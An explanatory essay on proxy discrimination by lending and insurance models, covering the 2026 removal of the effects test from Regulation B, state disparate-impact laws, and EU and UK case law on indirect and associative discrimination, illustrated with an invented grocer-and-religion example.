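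| | Current model | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Members approved, out of 200 | 60 | 84 |
| Others approved, out of 800 | 480 | 472 |
| Borrowers who default | 27 of 540 | 29 of 556 |

The current model fails the first step and passes the second, since predicting default is a legitimate need. The third step depends on how much the lender earns from a repaid loan and loses on a default. The alternative adds 14 borrowers who repay and two who don't. If a repaid loan earns $500 and a default costs $3,000, the lender makes $1,000 more with the alternative, and the current model would be hard to defend. If a default costs $4,000, the lender makes $1,000 less, and the two sides could dispute whether the alternative meets the lender's need "as well".

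The effects test applies even without proof that the model inferred anyone's religion, but it doesn't require equal approval rates. If every model with a smaller gap in approval rates lost a lot of money, the lender could lawfully keep approving members half as often as other applicants.

### The end of the federal effects test

In April 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible". In November 2025, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) proposed removing the effects test from Regulation B, its detailed rules under ECOA. It received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, and adopted the change as proposed. The final rule, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), came out on 22 April 2026 and took effect on 21 July.

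Regulation B now states that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act doesn't provide for an effects test. Neutral criteria can still be illegal if they are proxies "designed or applied with the intention" of helping or harming people because of a protected trait. This still covers a manager who chooses a proxy for that purpose, but probably not a model that learned the association without anyone intending it.

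The CFPB bases the change mainly on ECOA's wording. Other anti-discrimination laws contain phrases about effects. The Fair Housing Act, for example, forbids anyone to "otherwise make unavailable" a home because of race, and the Supreme Court relied on that phrase in *Inclusive Communities* (2015) when it held that the act covers disparate impact. ECOA has no such phrase. The effects test in Regulation B rested instead on a 1975 House committee report and a 1976 Senate committee report. The Senate report named *Griggs* as a guide for applying the law. The CFPB argues that committee reports can't add what is missing from the law's text.

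The CFPB also worries that lenders who fear disparate-impact claims will avoid new methods or adjust their policies to balance outcomes by race. It thinks such balancing could violate the constitutional guarantee of equal protection.

In *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*, the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC), an advocacy group, replies that the Supreme Court used ECOA's phrase "on the basis of" when it discussed disparate impact in *Griggs*. The group adds that Congress expressly had *Griggs* in mind and amended ECOA many times without removing the effects test. NCLC finds it hard to believe that regulators and courts misread the law for 50 years under presidents of both parties.

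Few appeals courts have looked closely at whether ECOA covers disparate impact, so fifty years of agreement that it does is weaker evidence than it sounds. By the CFPB's count, two have found that it does, with little discussion of the statute's text, and two have assumed so without deciding.

Another part of the Fair Housing Act, the section on home loans, weakens the CFPB's argument. That section has no phrase about effects either, yet the Supreme Court held that it covers disparate impact. The CFPB points out that the section also exempts property appraisers who consider factors other than race, which would be pointless if only intentional discrimination were illegal, and that ECOA has no such exemption. But the CFPB concedes in a footnote that Congress added the exemption well after it first passed the section, so the exemption is weak evidence of what the original words meant.

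Commenters also warned that intent is especially hard to prove when an AI model makes the decisions. The CFPB answered that proxies for intentional discrimination remain illegal, that disparate-impact liability could discourage AI models that expand access to credit, and that Congress decides the limits of the law. This answer covers a lender that uses a model to discriminate on purpose, but not one whose model picked up a proxy without the lender noticing.

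### What still reaches effects in the United States

On 27 May 2026, the National Fair Housing Alliance and three other organizations sued in federal court in Washington to have the rule set aside (*Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief*, 2026). They didn't ask the judge to suspend it in the meantime, according to the legal blog Consumer Finance Monitor, so lenders are subject to the new version. The two sides will exchange written arguments until 12 January 2027. According to the blog, the loser will probably appeal, and the Supreme Court's conservative majority may well agree with the CFPB.

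The Fair Housing Act still covers disparate impact, but only for housing and related loans, such as mortgages and home improvement loans, so it doesn't cover Anna's car loan. In January, the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD, 2026) proposed removing its own rules on disparate impact and leaving the matter to the courts. That would give borrowers and lenders less guidance on how to prove or defend against a claim, but it wouldn't overturn *Inclusive Communities*.

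Enforcement is shrinking too. In September 2025, HUD told the state agencies that investigate housing complaints on its behalf not to pursue disparate-impact claims, according to the Arizona Attorney General's *Attorney General Mayes Joins Coalition Challenging Trump Administration's Attack*. Fifteen states and the District of Columbia sued HUD in March 2026, as the National Law Review's *State AGs Sue HUD Over Guidance Narrowing Fair Housing Enforcement* (2026) reports.

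Several states are moving the other way. Illinois passed a Civil Rights Safeguard Act that will cover loans and credit cards from 1 January 2027. According to Orrick's *Illinois expands state disparate-impact liability to lending and credit decisions* (2026), a criterion with a discriminatory effect will be unlawful if it isn't necessary for a substantial, legitimate interest, or if another practice could serve that interest. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Illinois enacts disparate impact standard for credit decisions* (2026) calls the burden on lenders demanding, because they will have to show that no less discriminatory alternative exists. In the invented example above, the lender would have to run the expert's experiment itself.

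In December 2025, New Jersey adopted disparate-impact rules that cover lending, according to Sheppard Mullin's *New Jersey AG Announces Comprehensive Disparate Impact Rules*. New York's financial regulator reminded lenders that the state's law still applies, while a similar effort in Delaware stalled, according to the *September White Paper* (2026) from AFSA, a lenders' trade association. Lenders that operate nationally may therefore have to keep testing for unequal effects even if the new Regulation B survives.

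In 2025 the student lender Earnest agreed to pay $2.5 million after the Massachusetts attorney general alleged that its scoring model used the average default rate at an applicant's college. The attorney general argued that this penalized Black and Hispanic applicants. The default rate is a relational proxy, because an applicant who had never missed a payment could lose points when other students from the same college defaulted.

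Colorado has the most specific law on this kind of data, though it covers insurers, not lenders. Since 2021 it has restricted their use of "external consumer data", which includes social media habits, purchases and locations. An insurer discriminates unfairly if it uses such data when they correlate with a protected trait, such as religion or sexual orientation, and this hurts people with that trait disproportionately, by more than the data's reasonable correlation with the insurer's actual costs or risks justifies.

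Colorado's law does not require proof of intent to discriminate. It requires life insurers, and since 2025 car and health insurers, to have a system for managing these risks. In 2023 the state's insurance regulator also drafted a test in which life insurers would estimate every applicant's race from their name and address, then compare approval rates. If the rates differed by five percentage points or more and the difference was statistically significant, insurers would have to test the individual variables.

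### Does keeping the model show intent?

Suppose an auditor tells the lender that its model relies on shopping at a particular grocer and that most of the grocer's customers belong to one religion, and the lender keeps using the model. Nobody designed the proxy to disadvantage anyone, but the new Regulation B also covers proxies "applied" with that intention, and the lender now knows that its model uses a proxy for religion.

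Knowing that a proxy disadvantages a group probably isn't enough to make its use intentional discrimination. In *Personnel Administrator of Massachusetts v. Feeney* (1979), the Supreme Court upheld a state law that favoured veterans for government jobs, although over 98% of the state's veterans were men and legislators knew it. The Court held that intentional discrimination means acting "because of", not merely "in spite of", the effect on a group. *Feeney* was a constitutional case, but courts also use its definition in other discrimination cases. The lender would argue that it keeps the grocer as a signal because the signal predicts default, in spite of the effect on members of the religion.

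One possible reply draws on *Manhart*, where the pension fund also charged women more only because sex predicted its costs. If a borrower's choice of grocer predicts default *only because* it stands in for religion, then the lender is indirectly charging people for their religion.

The auditor can test this by adding religion to the model, which is how Prince and Schwarcz distinguish proxy discrimination from other unequal effects. If the 15-point deduction for the grocer falls to zero, the field was a proxy for religion. If it stays at 15, shopping there indicates something else, perhaps that people are short of money. A drop from 15 to 9 would be harder to judge, and neither case settles how large a drop is too large.

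The CFPB writes elsewhere in its rule that even reckless disregard for the law is "a form of intentional behavior". A borrower's lawyer could quote this against a lender that ignored its auditor, but it would be weak support because the passage concerns how heavily to punish a violation, not what makes a proxy illegal. A lender that turned down an equally profitable model with less unequal results would look worse, because it would have to explain why it preferred its current one. One trade group told the CFPB that parts of a disparate-impact claim could still serve as evidence of disparate treatment.

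If liability depends on intent, a lender has a reason not to hire an auditor. Some lenders asked the CFPB to confirm that they may still estimate applicants' traits to check for discrimination. The CFPB declined, saying such guidance would be too detailed for a regulation.

### Direct and indirect discrimination in Europe

European law makes a similar division but places the boundary differently. Direct discrimination means treating someone less favourably because of a protected trait. It requires no bad motive, and a company can almost never justify it. Indirect discrimination means applying a neutral rule that puts a group at a particular disadvantage, unless the rule is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim.

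Direct discrimination can cover a proxy that nobody chose for its link to a trait. In *James v Eastleigh Borough Council* (1990), a British council let people swim free once they reached the state pension age, which was then 60 for women and 65 for men. Mr James and his wife were both 61, but only he had to pay. The council only wanted to help pensioners, but the House of Lords held that it had discriminated directly on the basis of sex.

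However, the link between pension age and sex was exact, since at 61 every woman qualified and no man did. A model's proxies are seldom that exact. Even with ten informative contacts, the lender was only 82% sure of Ben's religion, so Ben would more likely have to claim indirect discrimination.

In *Essop v Home Office* (2017), candidates for promotion in the British civil service had to pass a test that older and ethnic-minority candidates failed more often, and nobody knew why. The UK Supreme Court held that the claimants didn't have to explain the difference. By the same reasoning, Ben shouldn't have to show how a model disadvantages members of his religion, as long as he can show that it does. The lender could still defend the model as a necessary way to predict default.

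The EU's directives cover race and sex in services such as lending, but they cover religion, disability, age and sexual orientation only in employment and training. In the EU, Ben would therefore need a national law that goes further. Britain's Equality Act 2010 also covers religion in services.

### Discrimination by association

Relational proxies also hurt people who don't have the trait, such as the non-member who lost six points for knowing members of the religion. Two judgments of the EU's Court of Justice help people in this position.

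In *Coleman* (C-303/06, 2008), a legal secretary in London who wasn't disabled said that her employer had treated her worse than other parents because her son was disabled. The Court held that this could be direct discrimination, because the law bans less favourable treatment on the ground of disability even when the person treated that way isn't disabled.

In *CHEZ* (C-83/14, 2015), a Bulgarian electricity company had put its meters six or seven metres up on poles in a mostly Roma district, where customers couldn't read them. Elsewhere it put them at eye level. The company said it wanted to stop tampering. Ms Nikolova, who ran a shop in the district and wasn't Roma, complained. The Court held that she could rely on the ban on ethnic discrimination because the measure disadvantaged her along with her Roma neighbours. It left the Bulgarian court to decide whether the discrimination was direct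 or indirect, and whether the company could justify it.

Affinity profiling groups people by their presumed interests instead of their traits. A platform might say that it targets people "interested in African American culture" and does not know who is African American. In *Affinity Profiling and Discrimination by Association in Online Behavioural Advertising* (2020), Wachter argues that discrimination by association should cover people in such a group whether or not they have the trait. A gay man could then complain without revealing that he is gay, and a straight man in the same group could also complain. Neither would have to prove that the platform had inferred anyone's sexual orientation.

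Suppose the lender refuses everyone who shops at the grocer. That includes 70 of the 100 members and 90 of the 900 non-members, so more than half of the people it refuses aren't members. If only members can complain, those 90 people have no claim, and Ben has to state his religion in court to make a claim.

But this argument needs a limit, because any criterion would fail if the court simply compared the grocer's customers with everyone else. The lender refused 100% of the customers and 0% of everyone else. Likewise, a rule against people with unpaid debts refuses all of them and nobody else. The court would first have to compare members with non-members, 70% against 10%, to show that the rule disadvantages a protected group. It could then let the other 90 customers complain too. *CHEZ* fits this order, because the meters clearly disadvantaged a mostly Roma district before anyone asked whether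 Ms Nikolova could sue.

*Coleman* fits less well, because a mother caring for her son has a much closer tie to him than a shopper has to the other people in the queue, and her employer knew about her son's disability. A court might accept Wachter's argument for indirect discrimination but refuse to treat an automatic correlation as direct discrimination, which the lender could hardly ever justify. Discrimination would also be hard to prove, as Wachter acknowledges. People rarely know which group a platform has put them in, or which adverts it has shown to others.

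### British law and guidance

Britain kept the result of *CHEZ* after leaving the EU. Since January 2024, section 19A of the Equality Act has let people without the trait claim indirect discrimination if they suffer substantively the same disadvantage as people who have it. The section would cover the 90 non-members if the lender couldn't justify its rule.

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British data-protection regulator, warns about proxies in its 2023 guidance on AI and adds that a system can comply with data-protection law but break the Equality Act, or vice versa. For inferred traits, the ICO considers whether an organization can or intends to infer something sensitive, or intends to treat people differently because of the inference. This gives intent more weight than the EU court's reading of Article 9 does.

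In a 2024 report on AI recruitment tools, the ICO criticized developers that guessed applicants' gender or ethnicity from their names and other details. Some had done this to check for bias, but the guesses weren't accurate enough for that, and applicants often didn't know about them. The ICO's position makes bias testing fairer to applicants but slower, since a company has to ask them about their traits and some will decline.

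In guidance issued in 2022, the Equality and Human Rights Commission told public bodies to assess how an AI system may affect people with different protected traits before they use it, and to keep monitoring it afterwards, because these bodies have a legal duty to consider equality. A private lender doesn't usually have this duty and may not look at its approval rates until someone complains.

### What each remedy would enforce

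Lawmakers who want to reach proxies that nobody chose have four main options:

| Remedy | Which ban it enforces | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| List the permitted inputs | Collecting; limits inferring by limiting data | Loses useful information |
| Ban named proxies | Collecting or acting on those proxies | Models can find substitutes |
| Require a less discriminatory alternative | Unequal results, up to a point | Repeated searches and disputes about accuracy |
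| Require outcome tests | Unequal results, if someone acts on the findings | Needs data on the trait |

California has used a list of permitted factors for car insurance since voters approved Proposition 103 in 1988. Insurers must base prices mainly on driving record, miles driven and years of experience, and they need the regulator's approval to use other factors. A similar list for lending might allow income, debts and past repayments. It would keep contacts and groceries out of the model. But Anna might have no past loans to show, and the lender would lose other evidence that she pays her bills. If few people in her religion borrow, the list could widen the gap in approvals. Income and debts can also reveal something about religion, so the list wouldn't completely stop implicit inference.

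Banning named proxies removes less information and is just as easy to check. It works better against contact lists than against purchases, because a model barred from using purchases at one grocer can still use purchases at thousands of other shops.

A duty to look for less discriminatory alternatives still works when one proxy replaces another, because it applies to a model's results, whichever variables produce them. It also lets lenders keep a useful proxy when nothing else predicts as well. But a lender may search and find little, since models with different variables can still make similar predictions for each group, as Gillis and Spiess found. The duty also has to specify how much accuracy or profit a lender must give up, or lenders will reject every alternative that costs them any money.

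Outcome testing makes the other duties enforceable, because a lender that doesn't know its approval rates by religion can't know whether it needs an alternative. Testing is hardest for the smallest groups. With 100 members in a sample and an approval rate of 30%, the margin of error is about nine percentage points, too wide to detect the five-point difference in Colorado's draft. Narrowing it to five points takes about 320 members. If members make up 5% of applicants, the lender would have to persuade roughly 6,500 people to state their religion.
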